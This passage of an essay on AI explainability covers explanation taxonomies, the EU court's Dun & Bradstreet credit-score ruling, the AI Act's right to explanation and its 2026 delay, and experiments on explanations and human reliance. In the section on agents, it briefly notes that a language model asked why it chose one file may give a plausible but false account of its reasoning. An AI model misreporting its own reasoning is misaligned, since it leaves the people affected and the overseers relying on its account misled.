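The differences between schemes are larger. Here is where each would put the sentence "With a third year at your address, you would have got the loan":

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Place of the sentence |
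|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Technical problem | No category of its own; a related method is under explaining the whole model |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Model and technique | Post-hoc, local |
| Machine-learning research as described by Nannini and colleagues | Mode of explanation, among other things | Causal |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Content | Contrastive, which they list as non-causal |
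| Miller | How people explain | Contrastive |
| Langer and colleagues | What stakeholders want | Depends on whether she wants to reapply or complain |
| ICO | What people want to find out | Impact |

Most of these entries are compatible because they classify explanations by different criteria. The exception is the disagreement about whether counterfactual explanations are causal. Sovrano and colleagues classify counterfactuals as non-causal explanations, but they also cite a proposal to use them to provide causal explanations under data protection law.

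The sentence is causal in the sense that another year at the address would raise the formula's score. It probably isn't causal in the sense that another year in the same flat would make the applicant better at repaying loans. Vredenburgh's "causal explanation" is closer to the second sense. A regulator who required "causal explanations" without defining the term could get either kind.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, traces disagreements in the field to four questions: what to explain, to whom, how and why. This accounts for many of the differences in the table, since the technical schemes concentrate on how to explain, while Langer and colleagues concentrate on to whom and why. Buchholz recommends choosing the means of explanation to suit its purpose. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake, for example, may need a copy of the credit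 report rather than a method for explaining the model.

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, concluded that relying on a single existing approach may not be enough, and discussed three remedies: a database of methods, a decision tree for choosing among them, and a new taxonomy that incorporates the others. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already attempted something similar to the last of these by combining ideas from more than fifty surveys.

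The database looks the most promising for methods like the counterfactual, because each entry can have several labels. A decision tree is easier for a busy lender to use, but its designers have to decide which question comes first. If they begin with the type of model, the lender may rule out some methods before considering what the applicant wants.

These remedies help with justification only if the categories include it. Sovrano and colleagues give it a clear place, while the ICO makes it the overall aim but scatters the material across its six types. Langer and colleagues can include it indirectly, since someone who wants lawful or fair treatment may need a justification. A person can use one of Miller's contrastive questions to ask for a justification ("why 3 points rather than 2?"), but the contrastive form doesn't distinguish a request for reasons from a request for causes. The schemes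 of Guidotti and Barredo Arrieta have no place for justification, because all the methods they sort describe models.

### When an agent makes the recommendation

These schemes are hardest to apply to an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of them itself. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with an agent built on a language model. The agent reads the application, requests a credit report, looks up the applicant's employer and recommends a refusal. Because it gathers its own information, the result can't be divided among a fixed set of three inputs. The agent may also make the decisive mistake early, for instance by opening the file of another woman with the same name.

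A 2025 review of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks, by Lee Sharkey and colleagues distinguishes two directions of research on the underlying models. Researchers can start with a component of a network and try to discover what it does, or start with a concept, such as a missed payment, and look for the components that represent it. Either approach could help a developer find out why the model tends to misread credit reports. But an applicant who wants to know which report the agent opened needs a record of the agent's actions.

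The ICO's draft of March 2026 recommends an audit trail that shows the key decision points and the factors considered at each, though it is not specifically about agents. Software can log which files an agent opened and when. The ICO also wants organisations to understand why a system rejected any alternatives it considered, which is much harder with an agent. The lender could ask the agent why it chose one file over another, but a language model can give a plausible answer that is false.

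The ICO told the government that it planned separate guidance on agentic AI for 2026/27. Until then, a lender could at least give the applicant the agent's relevant steps in order, with the source of each fact. She could then spot errors such as an account number that isn't hers, even if she can't judge the agent's reasoning.

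## The Austrian credit-score case: data protection law and the right to explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments, had produced the rating. The customer, known in the court papers as CK, asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her one. An Austrian court rejected the company's appeal. It found that the company had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by failing to explain properly why it couldn't.

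This decision was final, but it did not settle what the company had to send her. CK asked the administrative court in Vienna to enforce the decision, and in February 2022 that court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for national courts. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

Accounts of the case differ on how good CK's credit score was. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, calls it good, while Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, report that it was too low for a €10 contract. Both could be true if the operator set a high pass mark. Without an explanation, CK couldn't tell whether the score, the pass mark or her data had caused the refusal.

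### What the regulation requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires them at least to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

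Article 13 of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds. All three use almost identical words to require the organisation to provide meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision, its significance and its envisaged consequences. None of them mentions an explanation of a particular decision. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, as one of several safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

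### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that it would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so people could find out which factors mattered most or whether a lender's model was less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants.

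Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision, which an organisation can give only after making that decision. Organisations owe the information under Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, usually before any decision exists, so it has to be general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which also refers to the future. Lawmakers had also left explanation out of the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3), although they put it in the recital. On this reading, people had only a right to be informed. Wachter and her co-authors did not welcome that result and recommended adding a real right to explanation.

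Their argument is strong for Article 13, since a lender can't explain a refusal that hasn't happened, but weaker for Article 15, because someone can request information after a refusal. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it should at least enable her to use her other rights.

National courts often preferred the narrower reading. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. If the lender in earlier sections disclosed only this about its formula, an applicant would learn that missed payments count heavily in general, but not that hers had changed the outcome of her application.

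### Whose decision was it?

An applicant can demand an explanation only if the decision about her was automated. Credit agencies could say they only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. The lender could say its staff made the decision, but it couldn't explain a score it had bought.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

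This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was the phone operator that had turned her down. The division of labour is still a problem, because the agency can explain and correct the score but only the operator can offer her a contract. If the operator's pass mark was unreasonable, even a perfect explanation from the agency might not reveal that.

### How the Court reached its answer

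The Court of Justice began with the wording of Article 15, which refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* recounts that the word translated as "meaningful" has different senses across the GDPR's language versions, and that the Court treated them as complementary. The Court also read "logic" broadly. The phrase therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

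The Court then turned to the rest of the regulation, which requires organisations to communicate with people concisely and in plain language. Finally, it considered the main purpose of the information, which is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that they can't do this effectively without an explanation.

The Court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. This settles the main point in favour of Goodman and Flaxman, although the Court's reasoning is closer to that of Selbst and Powles. The Court found the right in Article 15, a binding provision that Wachter and her co-authors had read as requiring only a general description of the system.

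The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement. A company may not explain a decision by describing the method given in its brochure if the system used a different one. The requirement also strengthens Rudin's objection to explanations taken from a stand-in model.

### Which explanations are enough?

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, states that a person should be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how. According to the release, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

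Commentators disagree about how to interpret that suggestion. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, takes it to mean that such information might be sufficient in a credit case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents it as a required part of every explanation. The word "could" in the press release supports the more cautious reading, because it introduces an option.

The Court ruled that merely communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet the requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A company can still publish its formula alongside an explanation, although some summaries describe the ruling as a ban on disclosure. CDBF's summary is headlined *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, and Data Protection Report concludes that companies "should not" disclose their algorithms.

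Here is how the ruling would probably apply to the lender whose applicant scored 3 points and needed 4:

| What the lender sends | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code | No | Most applicants can't read it |
| A record of every calculation | No | It is neither concise nor easy to understand |
| The average importance of each factor | Probably not | It does not show how the lender used her data |
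| A decision tree that imitates the model | Doubtful | The lender did not actually apply that tree |
| "Another 500 euros a month would have got you the loan" | Doubtful on its own | She can't tell what other data the lender used |
| The three facts used, the points for each, the pass mark and a change that would have been enough | Probably | She can check the facts and see how they led to the refusal |

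The last row is easy for this lender because its formula has only three parts. It is less clear what a company with an opaque model must provide. Data Protection Report notes that counterfactual or individual explanations of such a model may take a lot of work and still be approximate. A company can at least check a counterfactual against its own model. It is harder to say *how* the model used two hundred pieces of data, since a short list of attributions is usually a simplification. The Court did not ban models that nobody can explain, but it did not exempt them from the duty to explain either.

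### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method, including which information it used and how, was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally excluded access to information if disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret.

The Court accepted that data protection is not an absolute right, and that a company's secrets and other people's privacy may justify limiting it. But any limit must be necessary and proportionate, and weighing these interests should not leave the person with no information. A national law can't decide the outcome of every case in advance, so Austria's general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR.

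The Court also held that a business that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides, instead of the business, how much the applicant may see. For example, if a lender wants to hide how many points it deducts for a missed payment, a judge could examine the formula and let the lender withhold the exact number, but require it to tell the applicant that the missed payment was decisive.

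Eric Loomis did not have that protection in Wisconsin. Neither he nor the judges who upheld his sentence had seen how COMPAS calculated his score. Under the Luxembourg ruling, someone independent would at least see the method before deciding to withhold it from him.

But the procedure has weaknesses. Data Protection Report asks which authority would be responsible for a global company, how it would protect the secret, and whether its staff would understand what they received. It is also unclear how a company could appeal against an order to disclose. An applicant would have to wait while others argued about these points. CK had already waited three years for the Court of Justice's answer alone, and few people would pursue a case that long over €10 a month.

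### Explanation for the sake of contesting

The Court required an explanation so that CK could understand the decision and challenge it. It did not require Dun & Bradstreet to win her trust, and it did not treat knowledge of the algorithm as valuable in itself. The EU's expert group had also moved to contestation as the justification in 2019. On this reasoning, an authority judges an explanation by whether the applicant can use it to get a mistake corrected.

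It is less clear whether the Court's justification covers other cases. An applicant may not dispute this year's refusal but may want to know how to qualify next year. Knowing how different data would have changed the result would help her, but the Court suggested providing this information to make the decision intelligible, not to advise applicants on how to behave. The ruling also does not settle whether people are owed reasons out of respect when they have nothing left to contest.

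The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, even after the broad reading in the SCHUFA case. Genuine human review may therefore exclude a decision from it, as it does under the British safeguards.

Courts and authorities will have to settle the details of what an explanation must include. Data Protection Report mentions a complaint by noyb, a privacy campaign group, to the Swedish data protection authority about how Swedbank calculates mortgage rates. A mortgage rate is not a yes-or-no decision, so the bank could hardly explain it by naming a single change that would have reversed the outcome. It might instead have to tell the customer how much each fact about her added to the rate.

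### Does the applicant need a justification instead?

Górski, a Polish legal scholar and computing researcher, argues that even a good technical explanation does not give a borrower what they need, which is a justification of the result. Using terms from the philosophy of science, he places explaining a result in the *context of discovery* and justifying it in the *context of justification*. We expect a judge to state the facts and the law and to argue from them to the result, not to describe her mood or which neurons fired while she considered the case.

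Górski compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish judge may rely on an expert, but she can't justify her judgment just by citing the expert's conclusion. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a low score. Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. He calls technical explanations that lack these elements a "regulatory fiction", because they let the company comply on paper without helping the customer.

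His evidence includes his own earlier research, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts marked to show which passages had most influenced an AI system. This finding is a good reason not to send customers the raw output of LIME or SHAP, but it is less relevant to a plain sentence telling an applicant that a missed payment lowered her score by 3 points.

One of Górski's own examples also shows that a justification could hide a factor in the decision. He imagines a model that refuses a 55-year-old but would have approved the same person at 50. This technical explanation reveals that age affected the result, which the applicant could use in a discrimination claim. If the bank had to give only a persuasive argument for the refusal, it could cite her debts and omit her age. Górski suggests that language models, constrained by logical rules, might one day draft justifications, but that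 would make it even easier to produce good reasons that played no part in the decision.

The two demands therefore work better together. The explanation establishes what the lender did, and the lender must then justify that decision, not a better one it might have made. Guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities already move toward combining them, calling for companies to say which categories of data they use and why they consider them relevant. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision.

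### The new rules on consumer credit

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2023, contains its own duty to explain. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. When a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Consumers can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review the result.

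The word "involves" means that the directive's duty applies whenever automated processing played a part, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The GDPR may instead require an applicant to show that the lender relied strongly on a score. Górski considers the directive's provision the central one for credit, because the right to explanation in the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

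The directive defines "logic" no more clearly than the GDPR does. Górski observes that the term could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Since the two laws use similar wording, courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which neither extreme would be enough.

Another part of Article 18 sets some of the standards a justification would have to meet. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. An applicant who learns that she lost points for moving house recently could ask what her address has to do with her finances, and the lender would have to do more than point to a pattern its model found.

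The directive would probably not have helped CK, though, because she wanted a phone service paid for month by month, which is not normally a credit agreement. She would still have to rely on the GDPR.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a statement that companies may make solely automated decisions under certain conditions. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition that had only limited exceptions.

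Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious. A draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, restored the wording of a right not to be subject to such automated decisions. This draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, but its preamble still allowed a company to automate a decision that a person could have made.

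The May draft would leave the reasoning in CK's case intact on these points. It does not amend Article 15, and it keeps the right to contest, from which the Court derived the need for an explanation. If the change led lenders to automate more decisions, more people could have a right to an explanation, though fewer would initially deal with a person.

A less noticeable amendment may matter more to someone like CK. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests under Article 15, or charge for them, when a person abuses the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could have argued that a customer who wanted an explanation to get a phone contract was abusing the right in this way. The Council's May draft would instead require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right, for example by provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

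The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the EU adopts a new text, the existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 remain the law.

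## The EU AI Act: what became of the principle in legislation

Under the GDPR, an employer may owe a rejected job applicant no explanation if a recruiter properly reviewed her application. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a right to explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of software. It turns other parts of the explainability principle into duties for the companies that build and use AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, and the right to explanation will probably have no practical effect before 2 December 2027.

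### One principle, several duties

Recital 27 of the Act cites the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements, including transparency, as "non-binding ethical principles". Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that draw on the guidelines. A job applicant therefore can't sue an employer for violating a principle of explicability and must instead rely on an article that imposes a specific duty on someone.

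The European Commission's web page *AI Act* justifies the law on the grounds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring.

Most of the duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or assessing claims for public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

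| Part of the ethical demand | Article | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 12 and 19 | The provider builds in automatic logs and keeps those it controls for at least six months |
| Explanations for professional users | 13 | The provider makes the output interpretable for the deployer and supplies instructions |
| Human control | 14 | The provider makes it possible for people to oversee and overrule the system |
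| Awareness | 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
| Reasons for a decision | 86 | The deployer explains the decision to an affected person who asks |

### What providers owe deployers

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system's instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For example, a supplier that knew its hiring software had trouble with unusual page layouts would have to warn employers.

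The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act's wording doesn't promote transparency by design over post-hoc explanations, although Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) interpret it that way in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include LIME or SHAP, and Article 13 contains neither of the rules Rudin suggested to discourage black boxes, so a provider could sell a neural network with a post-hoc tool attached.

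Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. This is close to what Robbins meant by meaningful human control. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A provider can satisfy much of this with a clear screen and an override button, but a recruiter with 2,000 applications to review may still never override the system.

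Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, but the right to explanation is in a different chapter, in Article 86. A provider therefore has no express duty to supply the information an employer needs to answer an applicant who asks for an explanation. An employer would be wise to include such a duty in the purchase contract.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions

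Article 86 was a late addition. The European Parliament inserted it in June 2023, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), an expert opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. Neither the Commission's draft nor the governments' negotiating position had contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace the article at least indirectly to an earlier study by Wendehorst, so she is interpreting a provision she helped to inspire.

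A person can demand an explanation if:

- a deployer made a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III
- the system is not a safety component of critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights
- no exception in EU or national law applies, and no other EU law already gives her the same right.

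The exception for critical infrastructure covers software that helps keep road traffic, digital networks, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe. Individuals probably lose little from it, because a program that closes a valve in a gas network seldom decides anything about a particular person. Wendehorst and Dorffner think these systems never fitted into Annex III.

The restriction to Annex III matters more. If software that reads medical scans is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, a patient whose tumour it misses can't use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. Emergency triage is in Annex III, so a patient whom a hospital puts at the back of the queue because of a triage program could ask for one.

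Because of the words "she considers", the applicant does not have to prove that an employer violated her rights before she gets an explanation. Requiring that proof would be unreasonable, since she may need the explanation to provide it. She does have to ask for the explanation, but according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a request in any form is enough, even a spoken one.

Another limit comes from Article 6(3), which removes a system from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. Most legal scholars think Article 86 does not apply to such a system. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the exemption applies at the provider's level, but they think an employer that buys high-risk scoring software and then claims to have given the scores little weight would still have to explain its limited use of them.

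### An applicant whose file a recruiter also read

In the earlier example, an employer's software credited an engineer with only five of her fifteen years' experience. If a recruiter saw her low score, read her CV quickly and rejected her, Article 86 could apply, because hiring software is in Annex III and Wendehorst and Dorffner give the refusal of a job interview as an example of a decision the article can cover.

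What she could demand depends on how the recruiter used the score:

| What the recruiter did | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected everyone below a pass mark without reading their files | Yes | Yes, for anything the GDPR does not already cover |
| Read her CV and gave the score some weight | Probably not | Probably |
| Read her CV without ever seeing the score | No | No |

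In the second case, the GDPR would still let the engineer ask for the data the employer holds about her. She might find the five-year figure that way, but the employer would not have to tell her how it had used the figure.

The "probably" under Article 86 is there because the Act's wording is inconsistent. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, while Recital 171 describes decisions based *mainly* on it. If courts follow the recital, an employer could say that the score was only one of several considerations. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader test, which is met if using the system could by its nature substantially influence the outcome. They argue that lawmakers must have meant to add something to the GDPR, which since the SCHUFA ruling already covers decisions that depend heavily on a score.

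This argument is weaker than it looks, because Parliament proposed the right six months before that ruling, when even a narrow version would have added something. But the article's wording supports its conclusion, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

Where Article 86 applies, the employer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's part in the decision and the main grounds for it. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The employer could write: "Our software gave you 41 points out of 100, and our recruiter saw this before she read your CV. She turned you down because the job requires ten years' experience and she believed you had five." The engineer could then immediately correct the recruiter's mistake about their experience.

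That answer does not explain how the software arrived at 41. It is unclear whether Article 86 requires such an explanation. The GDPR, where it applies, requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Article 86 covers more decisions, but the GDPR probably requires more detail about how the model works. The "main elements of the decision" under Article 86 should also include the recruiter's reasons, which are not part of the "logic" of automated processing. This partly answers Górski's complaint that technical explanations give people no justification, although the Act does not require the reasons to be good ones.

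The right will be harder to enforce than the GDPR's. The engineer first has to know that the employer used AI, so the notice required by Article 26(11) matters. A company that fails to give it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of Article 86 are not on the list of violations that carry this fine. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that governments must still set effective penalties for them, but have wide discretion in choosing those penalties.

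She could also complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that this procedure, unlike the GDPR's, is not meant to enforce an individual's rights. To get financial compensation, she would have to show that she would have won a challenge if she had received the explanation.

### The amendment of July 2026

The Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The delay became law in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in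 Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86. The amended Article 113 makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026 but sets later dates for some parts, including Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. It sets no later date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

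Article 86 seems to have nothing to apply to, however, because Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. In slides for national governments, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission concluded that under its own proposal Article 86 "may already apply", but without practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The final text has the same structure on this point.

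The title of Annex III refers back to Article 6, which undercuts the objection an applicant could raise that Article 86 cites the Annex III list directly and so the list can be read without Article 6. Article 111(2) is a further obstacle, because it applies the whole Act to high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply only if their design changes significantly from that date. Every hiring program in use today is therefore outside Article 86 for the moment, unless a court reads these provisions very differently.

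Law firms describe the scope of the delay differently. White & Case stress that it is limited to Chapter III and leaves other obligations for high-risk systems in place. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also describes a postponement of individual obligations and certain categories of system. But Cooley tells companies that their "full high-risk compliance obligations" have moved to December 2027, and SZA likewise expects both providers and deployers to have until then. The narrower description fits the wording of Article 113 better, but the broader one is closer to the practical result for an applicant. Before the amendment, Prajescu and Confalonieri gave 2 August 2027 as the date Article 86 would apply, but the original Act reserved that date for the products in Annex I.

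The exemption in Article 111(2) may matter more to job applicants than the sixteen-month delay. An employer that installs hiring software in 2026 and keeps the same design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. According to Cooley, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

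Spain objected during the negotiations that this would leave older systems without effective oversight. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it proposed applying the 2030 deadline to private companies too. The final text does not include this proposal.

### Standards still in preparation

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. In 2023 and 2025 the Commission requested standards for the high-risk requirements, which include transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, White & Case reported that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development.

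The Commission promised guidelines to bridge the gap and reminded governments that providers can comply without the standards, which are voluntary. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, notes that the Commission has published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. A supplier can use that guidance to determine whether Article 13 covers its software, but not how interpretable the software has to be.

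Companies can already use the 2025 international ISO/IEC specification on explainability, but it does not give them the same legal presumption, because it is not a European standard written at the Commission's request.

Even a full set of European standards would leave much of what Article 86 requires undefined. The standards are meant to spell out the requirements for high-risk systems, not what an employer should tell an applicant. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, among other subjects, but does not mention Article 86. Employers will have to work out what "clear and meaningful" means, probably from what the Court of Justice said about "meaningful information" in the Austrian case.

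### Was the delay justified?

When the Commission proposed the delay, Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted a retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. She criticises the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says they only provide more time.

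National governments disagreed too. According to their comments in the Council of the EU document, Estonia supported a delay because standards make compliance cheaper, and Germany wanted a fixed twelve-month extension. Austria preferred to keep the original date and postpone only the penalties, which would have let authorities advise companies and order corrections in the meantime.

The missing standards are a fairly good reason to delay Article 13, since without them a supplier can't easily tell how much transparency is enough. They are a much weaker reason to make applicants wait for explanations, because a recruiter needs no technical standard to tell someone that she saw a low score and thought the person lacked experience. The Consumer Credit Directive already requires similar explanations from lenders, and lawmakers did not delay it to wait for AI standards. Austria's proposal would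 have given applicants their explanations sooner while sparing employers fines for honest mistakes.

Raposo is right that delaying the requirements does not make them lighter, and White & Case also note that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". Whether that work is excessive depends on the duty. Testing and documenting a complex model can be expensive, but an employer whose recruiters note their reasons when they reject someone already has most of what Article 86 requires.

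## What experiments show about whether explanations serve their ethical purposes

The AI Act is based on two assumptions about how people behave: that a recruiter who can interpret a score is better at noticing a wrong one, and that an applicant can use the reasons she receives. Researchers have tested the assumption about professional users many times, with mostly disappointing results, but have tested the one about applicants much less.

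### Catching a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. The researchers varied only how they presented the model, showing a version with either two or eight features, with the weights visible or hidden.

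People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment was an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. The weights probably distracted people from the odd layout. The difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note about the layout.

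These results support AI4People's argument that people need to know how an AI would act in their place before they delegate a decision to it, since a short, visible formula did help people predict what the model would do. The results weaken the safety argument for explicability, at least where it relies on the user to spot errors. That argument still holds for developers, who have time to study a model, unlike participants pricing one apartment after another for a fixed fee.

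Language models can now write explanations in ordinary sentences rather than as a column of weights. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Advice from GPT-5.1 was right about 75 percent of the time. With the advice alone, participants judged 61.8 percent of the cars correctly, and a short explanation raised this to 63.9 percent. For other participants, who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, explanations raised the figure from 63.1 to 66.9 percent.

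The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often. Across both comparisons, explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected 40 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75 percent, well above any of the groups. If the advice had usually been wrong, agreeing with it more often would have made the decisions worse.

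Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People relied on the predictions significantly more with a neutral explanation than with none. An unplanned analysis found that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions. An employer that puts a fluent explanation beside each applicant's score may therefore make recruiters less likely to overrule the score, which is the opposite of what the AI Act intends.

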